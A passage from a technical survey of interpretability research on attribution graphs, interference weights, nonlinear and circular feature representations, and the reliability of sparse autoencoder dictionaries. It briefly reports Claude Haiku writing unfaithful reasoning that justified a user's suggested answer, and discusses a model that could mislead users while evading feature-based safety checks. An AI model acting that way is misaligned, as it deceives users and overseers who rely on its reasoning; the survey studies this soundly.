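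Attribution graphs do not explain why a model attends to particular parts of a prompt, and this gap matters for safety. In one experiment, Haiku was asked for a cosine it could not compute, and the prompt included a user's suggested answer. The model's written reasoning looked like an ordinary calculation, but the graph showed that this reasoning was unfaithful: the model had worked backwards from the suggestion to an intermediate result that would justify it. The graph could not show why the model attended to the suggestion. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of attention patterns in terms of pairs of features.

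Error nodes cause other failures. In one request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitalization, almost every node on the scrambled tokens was an error node, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

### Open tools and replications

Anyone can now build such graphs for openly available models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced a free library, which participants in the company's fellowship programme wrote with Decode Research. The library, available from PyPI as *circuit-tracer*, computes the graph, displays it and lets users test it by changing latents. The website Neuronpedia hosts an interactive version and a joint set of replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind.

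Training the transcoders takes the most computation. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a cross-layer transcoder with two million latents for Gemma 2 2B takes about 210 hours on one H100 GPU, and one with five million latents for Gemma 2 9B takes about 3,800 hours. Researchers can skip this step by using transcoders that others have already trained. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for example, uses existing transcoders with 163,840 latents each to study planning in Qwen-3 models. Lindsey and colleagues had found that, in about half of the poems they examined, Haiku activates latents for a rhyming word before it starts the line that ends with it.

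### Interference weights

The fixed part of each link, dᵢ · eⱼ, doesn't depend on the prompt, so researchers could calculate it for every pair of latents to get a wiring diagram of the whole model. However, the diagram would include links that the model doesn't use, because superposition makes the directions of some latents overlap, which gives them a nonzero link.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) explain this in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* by reinterpreting the 2022 toy model. The model's task is to copy each feature to its own output, so the entries of WᵀW are the weights from every input feature to every output. With enough dimensions, WᵀW would have ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else, but the weight between the two overlapping features in the earlier example is 0.2. The paper calls such by-products of having too few dimensions interference weights.

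They trained two toy models, each with 100 features in 20 dimensions, from different random starts. The weights required by the task were clearly positive in both models, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. Bricken and colleagues had seen a similar pattern when they compared the weights from latents to output tokens in two one-layer transformers. For the base64 latent, some spurious weights were as large as real ones, so ignoring small weights would not separate the two. The three researchers reproduced this overlap in a toy model with more complicated connections.

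Researchers have considered two definitions of a real weight. Under the first, a weight is real if it remains after they unfold the network into a larger one with a unit for each feature, where training no longer has to fit the weights into a small space. Under the second, a weight is real if deleting it raises the loss. Neither test is practical for all the weights of a large model, since 30 million latents form hundreds of trillions of pairs.

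Attribution graphs avoid most of the problem of interference weights because they multiply each weight by an activation. A spurious weight between two latents that are never active together does not appear in any graph. Olah, Turner and Conerly say that avoiding interference weights was a major reason for designing the graphs this way. The drawback of this design is that each graph covers only one prompt.

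Ameisen and colleagues tried to recover general links by weighting each one by how often its two latents are active together:

weight × average(aᵢaⱼ) / average(aⱼ)

For a latent that prepares the 18-layer model to name a game, many of the largest raw weights were links to unrelated latents. After the correction, far more of the top links made sense. But the correction also removes links through which one latent suppresses another, because the two are rarely active together. In Haiku, for example, latents for familiar names suppress "can't answer" latents that are active by default. If that suppression happens by mistake, the model may invent an answer.

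The analysis worked better when restricted to a narrow subject. Among latents active on addition problems, most links in the wiring diagram were interpretable. Nobody has a comparable diagram for a whole language model, and Olah, Turner and Conerly think interference weights may be the main obstacle.

They also suggest that alignment researchers may be able to ignore these weights, but say the idea needs serious scrutiny. One reason for doubt is that interference may cause adversarial examples. An unusual input can activate latents that never occur together in ordinary text, and a spurious weight between them then affects the output. The safety claims in the 2022 plan were meant to cover such inputs too.

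### Whether the graph shows the model's own mechanism

A transcoder can reproduce a layer's output by a different method than the layer uses. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares this to sorting, where many algorithms give the same result. The error nodes make the outputs match on the original prompt, but they do not guarantee that the substitute would respond to a change as the original does.

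Ameisen and colleagues measured this on the 18-layer model. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first latent from the model. Some of this agreement is built in, because the experiments force direct effects to appear. They also made the same small change to the substitute and to the original model. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the differences then grew from layer to layer. Larger dictionaries were, if anything, slightly less faithful.

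Cross-layer transcoders in particular tend to shorten chains of reasoning. Suppose the model computes one thing in layer 1 and uses it to compute another in layer 2. Separate latents for the two steps can add up to 2λ to the sparsity penalty, while a single layer-1 latent that writes both results adds at most λ. Absorption lowers the penalty in the same way. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a toy model of yes-or-no logic whose true circuit is known. The transcoder replaced a circuit of several steps with a sum of one-step circuits that gave the same answers.

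This tendency would remove an intermediate step such as Texas rather than invent one, so it does not undermine the main finding about Dallas. It does make the direct path from Dallas to Austin harder to interpret, because Haiku may have this shortcut or the transcoder may have merged two of the model's steps into one.

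## Whether features are linear, one-dimensional and independent

The 2022 toy model treated features as linear, one-dimensional and, in most experiments, independent. Sparse autoencoder researchers adopted the same assumptions, and all three have since been tested on trained networks.

The weak version of the linear representation hypothesis is that networks represent some features as directions, and the strong version is that they represent all features this way. The Golden Gate Bridge latent and word embedding arithmetic support the weak version, but no number of such examples can establish the strong one.

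Besides the examples, Elhage and colleagues had other reasons to expect linear representations to be widespread. Most of a network's computation is matrix multiplication. A neuron that matches a pattern naturally responds more strongly to a closer match, so its output is already a linear code. A neuron in the next layer can read a feature from a direction in one step, but it would need a nonlinear code to be decoded first. They also warned that whether a representation is linear depends on what one counts as the features, and research on a board game soon showed how much this matters.

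### A prediction about Othello

Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote "Toy Models of Superposition", and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the next move in games of Othello made up of random legal moves. A small neural network with one hidden layer could use the model's activations to classify each square as empty, black or white with high accuracy. When they changed the activations until this network's output matched a different board, the model played moves that were legal on the new board. The model therefore seemed to compute the board state and use it, but linear classifiers could not recover that state from the activations.

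This was evidence against the hypothesis. Chris Olah replied that the model might be using a different set of features, which would be linear. Neel Nanda independently reached the same conclusion and tested it, as he describes in a comment published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues. The model plays both sides, and Nanda found that it represents each piece as "mine" or "theirs" relative to the player about to move. A linear classifier could recover the board from the activations in these terms. Moving the activations along the classifier's directions also changed the model's representation of the board, and the model again played moves that were legal on the changed board.

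The earlier classifiers failed because a piece's color depends on the product of two features. Let s be 1 for a piece that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's piece, and let t be 1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. A piece is black when s × t is 1, so a direction that corresponds to black pieces on one turn corresponds to white pieces on the next. No weighted sum of s and t equals s × t.

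Nanda regards the case as a natural experiment that could well have refuted the hypothesis. The prediction was informal, but Olah made it when the evidence pointed the other way. It held for one small model of one game, which supports only the weak version. The case also shows how hard the strong version is to refute. When a linear classifier fails, there may always be another choice of features that would work, and researchers can only rule out the choices they have thought of.

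### Codes that use size instead of direction

Elhage and colleagues described what a truly nonlinear code could look like. It packs two numbers x and y, each between 0 and 1, into a single number t:

t = (⌊Zx⌋ + y)/Z

The brackets mean rounding down, and Z is a whole number. With Z = 10, the values x = 0.37 and y = 0.6 give t = 0.36. The first decimal digit of t shows that x lies between 0.3 and 0.4, and the remaining digits give y exactly. A network can't compute the sudden jumps in this formula but can approximate them with steep slopes. Even with Z = 3 and fairly gentle slopes, the code had a lower error on dense features than storing only one of the two numbers or their average.

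Toy Models of Superposition gives reasons to doubt that large models use such nonlinear codes much. The model would have to unpack the numbers before it could compute with them, and training might not find the finely tuned slopes. In the paper's example, packing and unpacking took 36 neurons before the code beat linear compression. The paper also offers the intuition that superposition would do better than these codes for sparse features in many dimensions.

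*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Potts and colleagues, 2024) found a related code in trained networks. A recurrent network reads tokens one at a time and stores all its memory of them in one fixed-length vector. The researchers trained such networks to repeat a sequence of tokens. The smallest ones stored the token at each position at a different order of magnitude rather than in a different direction.

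Decimal digits work in a similar way. If a network stores the digits 3, 7 and 2 as 3.72, all three lie along the same axis. No fixed direction gives the second digit, because the 7 can be read only after finding the 3 and subtracting it. To check their account, Csordás and colleagues learned a scaling factor for each position and used these factors to predict and change individual tokens.

This is a counterexample to the strong version if that version covers all neural networks. It is weaker evidence about language models, because the task was artificial and the networks were not transformers. Larger recurrent networks also learned linear representations of the same sequences, so a network may use the size code only when it is too small for a linear one.

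### Circles of days and months

A feature can also be linear without being one-dimensional. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need several dimensions at once. They accept that activations are sums of features but let each feature occupy a small subspace instead of a single direction.

Any two features can be written together as a pair of numbers, so the researchers needed a way to exclude mere pairs. They call a feature reducible if rotating and shifting its coordinates splits it into parts that are statistically independent or, roughly, never active together. Latitude and longitude might be an example of independent parts, and dog breeds an example of parts that are never active together. A circle is not reducible in either way. Its coordinates depend on each other, because if the horizontal coordinate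 of a point on a circle of radius 1 is 0.6, the vertical one must be 0.8 or −0.8. The coordinates are also usually active together, because most points have two nonzero coordinates however the axes are rotated.

To find such features, Engels and colleagues grouped the latents of existing sparse autoencoders by the similarity of their directions. They then reconstructed activations from one group at a time and looked at the shape the points formed. In GPT-2, the days of the week lay in order around a circle in one group's reconstruction, as did the months in another's and the years of the twentieth century in a third's. These three groups ranked 9th, 15th and 28th out of 1,000 on a combined score for irreducibility.

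They next tested whether models use the circles. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions such as "Two days from Monday is", and Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29. On similar questions about months, the two models got 125 and 143 out of 144 right, respectively. The researchers replaced a day's position on the circle with that of another day and set the rest of that token's activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole activation. When they tried points inside and outside the circle, the answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

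Intervening on the plane picked out by the autoencoder's latents also worked. The researchers scored each intervention by how much the model preferred the old answer to the new one, so a negative score means success. In layer 8 of Mistral, the autoencoder's plane scored −2.01 and a circle fitted directly to the prompts scored −2.58. The autoencoder's plane carried over better to layer 6, where it scored −2.32 while the circle fitted in layer 8 scored 0.03.

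These experiments are good evidence that the plane matters to the model's answers. GPT-2 has the same circles but got only 8 of the 49 weekday questions right, so having the circles is not enough to answer correctly. Engels and colleagues found few other multidimensional features that they could interpret. They did not know whether such features are rare or have more than two dimensions, or whether their method missed them.

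### A ring or seven points

In the autoencoder reconstructions, the days of the week were at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between them. Engels and colleagues tested whether the space between the days was meaningful by putting "very early" or "very late" before a day. In Mistral, "very early" moved the activation towards the previous day and "very late" moved it towards the next, as if the circle represented continuous time.

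Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced the shift but drew a different conclusion. They gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences that combined 22 clock times with the seven days. The time moved an activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Almost all the variation due to clock time (99.8 per cent) lay outside the plane of the ring.

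An intervention confirmed that the model represents the time outside the ring of weekdays. In sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activation halfway to the next or previous day changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance along the direction that separates early from late made the predicted time 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later.

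Gupta and colleagues also moved an early-layer activation around the ring in equal steps. The model's output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. When a sentence expressed doubt between two days, the activation moved inwards from one of them rather than around the ring towards the other. Activations from web text did not fill the gaps between days either. The surrounding words shifted the activations for all seven days together, and seven separate clusters remained once the researchers subtracted this shift.

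Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven states arranged in a circle. They are cautious about the evidence from sensitivity, because low sensitivity may not reliably identify the activations a model normally produces, and because the scores for weekday names explained part of the pattern. They also point out that weekdays are already discrete, so a continuous quantity such as colour might behave differently.

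The seven days of the week could be seven one-dimensional features. If their directions form a regular heptagon of radius 1, the projection onto Monday's direction is 1 on Monday, 0.62 on Tuesday or Sunday, and less on any other day. Because only one day is active at a time, a threshold of 0.8 would separate Monday from the rest. This account needs no two-dimensional feature, but it does not explain why Tuesday lies next to Monday.

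Finding a circle also doesn't establish how a model calculates. Gupta and colleagues cite 2026 work by Feucht and colleagues in which models represented cyclic concepts in a circle but didn't compute with it. According to that work's title, Llama reasons about such concepts by adding in base 10.

### What a dictionary does to a curve

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), from Anthropic, describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters in the current line, a quantity with many more values than the day of the week. The model uses this count to predict where lines will break in text with a fixed line width. It represents the count as a position along a curve that bends through a few dimensions. Attention heads twist the curve to compare the count with the line width and estimate how much room is left.

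A sparse dictionary for the same model represents the count with a family of latents rather than a single latent whose value is the count. Each latent is active over a range of counts, and neighbouring ranges overlap. The paper compares them to place cells, brain cells that each fire when an animal is in a particular location. Each latent is easy to understand on its own, but studying only one would not reveal the curve or the twist.

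Dictionaries cut up curves for a geometric reason. Suppose a feature can be anywhere on a circle of radius 1 and only one latent may be active at a time. With 12 latents spaced evenly around the circle, the worst reconstruction error is sin 15°, or 0.26. With 24 latents it is 0.13, so halving the error takes twice as many latents. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* proves a general version. If a feature fills at least a small patch of directions in d dimensions and at most k latents, with k smaller than d, may be active for it, the number of latents must be at least

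C × (r/ε)^((d − k)/k)

where r is the feature's size, ε is the allowed error and C is a constant. For one latent at a time and a three-dimensional feature, halving the error quadruples this minimum.

If enough latents can be active together, d perpendicular directions can reproduce every point exactly, so the problem disappears in principle. The L1 penalty still favours cutting, as it favours absorption, because one dedicated latent incurs a smaller penalty than two used together. The paper proves that adding any in-between direction lowers the loss when a feature is spread evenly over a circle or sphere and λ is not too large. The proof assumes the best possible coefficients for each input and does not cover TopK autoencoders.

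This is another reason why the number of latents does not equal the number of features. A dictionary with more latents can divide the same curve into smaller pieces. This can happen even without superposition, for example when the curve is a single circle in two dimensions.

### The objection from geometry

Jake Mendel raised a broader objection in *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* (2024). If activations are just sparse sums of features, the feature directions only need to overlap little enough to keep interference low. In the toy model with independent, equally important features, swapping any two features' directions leaves the loss unchanged. In language models, however, the arrangement of directions reflects meaning. For example, the days of the week form a circle, and latents for related subjects lie close together. Mendel argues that this arrangement carries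 information about the model that the superposition hypothesis leaves out.

The objection applies most directly to the toy model's independent features. Elhage and colleagues also trained models on correlated features, and those models placed related features side by side when they had too few dimensions. But the features were correlated in simple pairs and sets, unlike the much more complex correlations in real text.

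*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) gave the toy model more realistic data. Its features are the 10,000 most common words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding words such as "the" and "of". For each stretch of text, the input has a 1 for every word that appears and a 0 for every other word. The network is the same ReLU autoencoder as in 2022. The features are still one-dimensional and known in advance, but they now occur together as words do in real text.

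With such data, interference can help. Suppose two words always appear together and share one dimension, each with a weight of 1/√2. When both are present, each word contributes ½ to its own output and ½ to the other's, so both outputs are exactly 1. When both are absent, both outputs are 0. The network therefore reconstructs both words exactly, using one dimension instead of two. Merging the words loses no information because each is either present or absent and always matches the other, whereas in the 2022 experiments, features that occurred together had unrelated values.

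Real words are less tightly linked, but Prieto and colleagues found the same effect. The word "December" raises the output for "Christmas", but if all twelve months are present, their contributions nearly cancel. In 81 per cent of the test samples containing "Beatles", the network reconstructed the word better in context than alone. When the context suggests a word that is absent, the ReLU and a negative bias suppress the false signal, as in the original toy model.

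The months formed a circle in a network with 1,000 dimensions. Principal component analysis produces the same circle from the word data alone, in which January appears more often with December and February than with August. Although the directions of the months overlapped in the network, a linear decoder explained 98 per cent of the variance in the months. Overlap had not helped a linear decoder when the features were independent.

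Words with related meanings also formed clusters. The clusters were distinct with 200 dimensions, weaker with 800, and distinct again when the researchers trained the 800-dimensional network with weight decay. To keep features apart and filter out interference, a network needs a direction of length about 1 for each feature, so its squared weights add up to about the number of features. To exploit the correlations, it needs squared weights that add up to only about the number of dimensions. Weight decay penalises squared weights, so it favours the second solution.

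Prieto and colleagues answered a good part of Mendel's objection. Superposition can arrange features by meaning when the features are correlated, so the problem was more the assumption that features are independent than the assumption that they are one-dimensional. But their network only has to reconstruct lists of words, and nobody has shown that the circles in language models arise in the same way. In their network, the circle of months disappeared as the number of dimensions grew, earlier than a similar pattern for Roman numerals. They also have no complete theory of when a network uses correlations and when it filters out interference.

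### Shapes that come from the task

Correlations in the data cannot explain every circular arrangement of features. Small networks trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, arrange the numbers in circles even though every pair of numbers occurs together equally often. Prieto and colleagues therefore distinguish features that represent the presence of something, such as the word "cat", from features that represent a value, such as an angle or a coordinate.

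The researchers illustrated value features with a network that learned the relative positions of the 1,000 most populous cities in the United States, such as Seattle being north-west of Denver. Each pair of cities appeared only once. A linear probe trained on some of the cities explained 98 per cent of the variance in the coordinates of the others. The network's accuracy fell from 98 to 93 per cent when the researchers kept only the directions for these coordinates and set everything else to zero, and to 22 per cent when they removed only those directions.

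The network's map consists of one direction for north–south and another for east–west. A clock-face circle likewise consists of a sine and a cosine, each of which a linear probe can read. Whether such a pair counts as one two-dimensional feature or two one-dimensional features depends partly on the definition. Engels and colleagues would count the circle as one two-dimensional feature because its coordinates depend on each other. Under either definition, the useful description is a pair of continuously varying numbers, and a dictionary that cuts the circle into pieces hides that description.

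Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether a shape matches how its features occur together in the data. A match suggests that the shape comes from correlated presence features, while a shape without such correlations suggests that it comes from values the task requires. They have applied this check only to their small networks, and a language model could have learned the calendar for both reasons.

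### Dictionaries of subspaces

If some features span several dimensions, a dictionary can use subspaces as its units. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* reports a version for GPT-2 with 4,096 groups of six directions. For each token, the encoder keeps the 20 groups with the strongest total activation and sets the others to zero. This sparsity constraint applies only to the choice of groups, so it doesn't penalize using several directions within a group. A separate penalty shrinks unnecessary dimensions within each group.

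The ordinary and new dictionaries for Mistral-7B represent months differently. In the ordinary one, 77 latents responded to the names of months, and the 12 main ones supplied 28 per cent of the activation. In the new one, eight groups responded to the names, and two of them supplied 67 per cent. One of those two contained all twelve months in a complete ring.

On GPT-2, the researchers compared the design with TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders that had the same number of directions and the same training data. The table gives the best of these three autoencoders' results on each measure.

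| Measure on GPT-2 | Best ordinary autoencoder | Groups of six directions |
|---|---|---|
| Language model's performance kept | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Absorption in families such as weekdays and colours | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| Correctly identified members of such families | 68.9% | 86.2% |
| Score for automatic descriptions | 88.4% | 83.2% |

The comparison of absorption in families is not quite even, because the researchers scored a whole group as one unit but scored ordinary latents individually. Their test of identifying members is fairer because it allowed every design up to six directions, and the group still distinguished weekdays much more reliably. Absorption of first letters also fell, and the researchers scored every direction separately for that measure.

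A single group can respond to several concepts, an ambiguity that single latents were meant to remove. One group in GPT-2 responds to days, months, years and seasons, each in its own region of a six-dimensional space, so we can't tell which of them the text mentions just from knowing that the group is active. This may be why the automatic descriptions scored lower. The researcher also has to choose the maximum number of dimensions in advance. Reducing it from six to two raised absorption in families to 43 per cent, almost the level of the best ordinary autoencoder.

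Identifying a subspace also doesn't establish what its points mean. The weekday subspace would contain the seven states that Llama uses and the gaps between them, which seem to represent nothing. Researchers still have to find the shape inside each group and test whether moving along it changes the model's behaviour as expected.

### The strong feature hypothesis

Subspace dictionaries still rest on the assumption that a model's activity consists of separate units that researchers could list. Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind questioned this assumption in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). He accepts that many features are linear but doubts the further claim that features are the basic units of everything a network does, so that a complete list of them would explain the network.

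Smith argues that a system can have a property without representing it anywhere. His example, from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is a chess program that plays as if it thought it should get its queen out early. This description is accurate and helps an opponent predict the program's moves. But nothing in the program represents the idea, which is only a result of how the rest of the program works, so a complete list of what the program represents would not include it.

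The example shows that this is possible, but not how much of a language model works this way. Features might still explain the preference for early queen moves, since someone who understood how the program's parts interact might be able to see it. But that explanation would need more than a list of the parts, no matter how many dimensions each part can have. The worrying case for the 2022 safety plan is a model that tends to mislead its users under some conditions without having any feature for doing so. Elhage and colleagues had hoped to show that a model's deception features take no part in certain circuits, and a model with this tendency could pass that test.

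## Whether dictionaries find the model's own features

Researchers can't compare the directions a dictionary learns from a language model with the true ones, as they can in the toy model, so they judge the dictionary by indirect signs, such as low reconstruction error and latents that are easy to describe. These signs are good evidence that the dictionary contains the model's own features only if a dictionary without those features would do clearly worse.

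### When sparse recovery is guaranteed

Features are identifiable if only one set fits the data and the stated assumptions, ignoring order and scale. Suppose every activation is a multiple of (1, 1). The model might have one feature with that direction, or two features that always occur together at equal strength. The two could have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), or (0.3, 0.8) and (0.7, 0.2). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that no reconstruction objective can reliably separate features that always occur together without further assumptions.

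Researchers usually also assume sparsity, but this is not enough if the directions are too similar. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists low overlap between directions as one condition that can make sparse codes unique, but adds that it is poorly understood whether trained dictionaries meet such conditions. It also argues that the usual one-step encoder is too simple to compute the codes that have mathematical guarantees. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) is more encouraging. It proves that the smallest set of features that fits the data can be identified, even if the number of features is unknown. The conditions include a limit on how many features each data point contains and at least as many data points as features.

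Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied a simplified autoencoder with shared encoder and decoder weights, no bias and no sparsity penalty. They assumed that features are independent and that any interference is negative. In the limit of extreme sparsity, if there are as many latents as features, the true set of features is the only optimal solution. As in the toy model, the ReLU removes all negative interference when only one feature is active.

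When several features are active, their values can be lost. In one of Cui and colleagues' examples, three features share two dimensions, and the second and third have opposite directions. Feature values of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8 produce the activation (0.5, 0.2). The autoencoder assigns the features values of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the second feature, which was the strongest, appears weaker than the first. The autoencoder has the right directions and reconstructs the activation perfectly, but both sets of values produce the same activation, so no method could distinguish them from that activation alone.

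The directions can be wrong too. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) showed in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* that autoencoders, transcoders and crosscoders can all reach zero reconstruction error without recovering a single true feature. For example, suppose the true features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), never active together, and the dictionary has three latents with the directions (0.71, 0.71), (0.71, −0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Activating the first two latents at 0.71 each gives (1, 0), and activating the first and third at 0.71 each gives (0, 1). Reconstruction is exact, although every latent is at least 45 degrees away from both features. An L1 penalty would be lower for the true directions, at λ per input instead of 1.41λ. A TopK autoencoder that allows two active latents has no such penalty, so its loss is the same for both dictionaries.

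Training can also get stuck. Tang and colleagues describe an example with two perpendicular features and two latents, one of them dead. The live latent responds to both features and outputs (½, ½) for either. Small changes to the encoder alone or the decoder alone do not reduce the error, even though a perfect solution exists. This helps explain why resetting dead latents works. Tang and colleagues propose tying some latents to directions that researchers already know, and report that this improves recovery, though it helps only where such directions are available.

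### Larger dictionaries

Feature splitting turned Bricken and colleagues' base64 latent into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested the conjecture that ever larger dictionaries approach an ideal set of features. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique and complete and its units cannot be divided further.

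"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested whether dictionaries are complete by moving latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. It used eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents. If an added latent improved the reconstruction, the smaller dictionary had been missing information. If the latent made the reconstruction worse, the smaller dictionary already represented that information, which was now counted twice. Trying every combination would have taken too much computation, so the paper classed a latent as new if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. Latents below this threshold tended to improve the reconstruction.

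By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary were missing from the dictionary of 768. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure". The smaller dictionary's squared error rose from 2.70 on other inputs to 3.29 on inputs that activated this latent, while the larger one's rose only from 2.23 to 2.52. Larger dictionaries thus add new information as well as splitting old latents, so the small dictionaries were incomplete. A large enough one might still be complete.

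The second test was whether latents can be divided. Leask and colleagues trained another sparse autoencoder on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to represent each direction. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into components for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a latent's components, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The components resembled the latents of a small dictionary trained directly on GPT-2's activations.

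This is good evidence that larger dictionaries combine concepts that smaller ones keep apart, as expected from the pressure for sparsity. It is weaker evidence that the combinations are not features of the model. The components explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the latents' directions, so they don't fully account for the latents. Related features can also have overlapping directions, as Prieto and colleagues found in networks trained on word data. "Einstein" could share a component with "scientist" and still be one feature that later layers use as a whole.

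Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size is correct, and they advise researchers to try several for each task. They are unsure whether canonical units exist. They studied only two language models, and their dictionaries were all smaller than Anthropic's.

### Different random seeds

Dictionaries of the same size can differ as well. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK autoencoders on the sixth MLP layer of Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 latents and saw the same eight billion tokens in the same order, so only their random starting weights differed. They then used an algorithm to pair each latent in one dictionary with a latent in the other, maximizing the average cosine similarity. They counted a latent as shared if pairing by encoder directions and by decoder directions gave it the same partner,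 and both similarities were at least 0.7.

The two dictionaries shared only 42 per cent of their latents. For Llama 3 8B, dictionaries of 131,000 latents shared 30 per cent. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries on the Pythia layer, about 35 per cent of the latents in a typical one still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Shared latents were easier to describe on average, but some unshared latents were also clear. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.87 out of 1 in an automated test, although its cosine similarity with its partner in the other dictionary was only about 0.1.

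The overlap depended on the autoencoders' design. On GPT-2, those with an L1 penalty shared more latents than TopK ones, and earlier studies of smaller ReLU dictionaries had found that over 90 per cent of latents were shared. Longer training increased the overlap. Larger dictionaries reduced it, which is evidence against the hope that dictionaries converge on one set of features as they grow. Google DeepMind's researchers told Paulo and Belrose that all the Gemma Scope autoencoders started from the same random seed, so some comparisons that use them may not reveal how much latents depend on the seed.

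One reply is that latents that differ between runs matter little. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that stable latents carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while unstable ones have weak individual effects and mostly respond to rare surface forms. It also reports that autoencoders trained on artificial data can recover the subspace that a group of features occupies without recovering the individual features. This can happen when a feature has several dimensions. If its values spread evenly over a plane, any two perpendicular directions in that plane describe them equally well, so two runs can recover the same plane but different latents.

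This makes the low overlap less of a concern for describing a model's typical behaviour, but it still matters for safety, because a rarely active latent contributes little to average error even if it represents something dangerous.

Other researchers want to train autoencoders so that independent runs agree. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, propose measuring this agreement as the average similarity between matched latents. They reached 0.80 with TopK autoencoders on language-model activations, which shows that design and training choices matter a great deal. This figure is an average similarity, not the percentage of latents that match, so it is not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) also aims to improve agreement,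 by constraining the autoencoder's weights.

On artificial data, Song and colleagues found that agreement between runs reliably indicated whether an autoencoder had recovered the true features. But runs can also agree without recovering them. Absorption lowers the training loss, so separate runs could all learn the same faulty latent.

Paulo and Belrose regard a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, which need not be unique. That is enough for some claims but not others. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced Haiku's Texas latents with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", and this result does not depend on those latents being the only possible description. Such a dictionary gives weaker support to a claim that a model has no circuit of a certain kind, because another training run might have produced a latent that reveals one.

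### Networks with random weights

Another way to check a method is to apply it where there is nothing to find. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in the study of randomly initialised transformers mentioned earlier, now titled *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size, and with the models as they were before training. As a further control, they gave a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding.

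A language model wrote descriptions of 100 latents from each autoencoder, then used them to judge whether the highlighted tokens in a passage had activated the latent. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. In the smallest models, trained weights scored more clearly above random ones. This agrees with Bricken and colleagues, who had distinguished a trained one-layer model from a scrambled one.

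A sparse autoencoder can find readable latents in a random network because text is itself sparse. Suppose the inputs are sparse sums x = Dz, where z lists the active features and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying x by any weight matrix W gives (WD)z, a sparse sum of the same features with new directions. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues also found signs that a random network with a nonlinear function can make its inputs look sparser. They did not determine which effect explains the readable latents in random transformers.

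In random networks, latents tended to respond to one or a few tokens, while in trained networks the latents of later layers responded to a wider range, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. The automated scores did not reflect this difference, since a latent for a single word is very easy to describe. Heap and colleagues therefore do not claim that sparse autoencoders fail on trained models, but they recommend random networks as a routine control.

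### Dictionaries that barely learn

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the dictionary instead of the model. They started with artificial data that had 32 times as many features as dimensions, whereas Conjecture's artificial data in 2022 had twice as many. About 20 of the 3,200 features were active at a time, and each autoencoder had the correct number of latents and the correct L0.

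When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders recovered almost none, although they explained about 67 per cent of the variance. Only three of the 3,200 features had a BatchTopK latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to find the features' directions.

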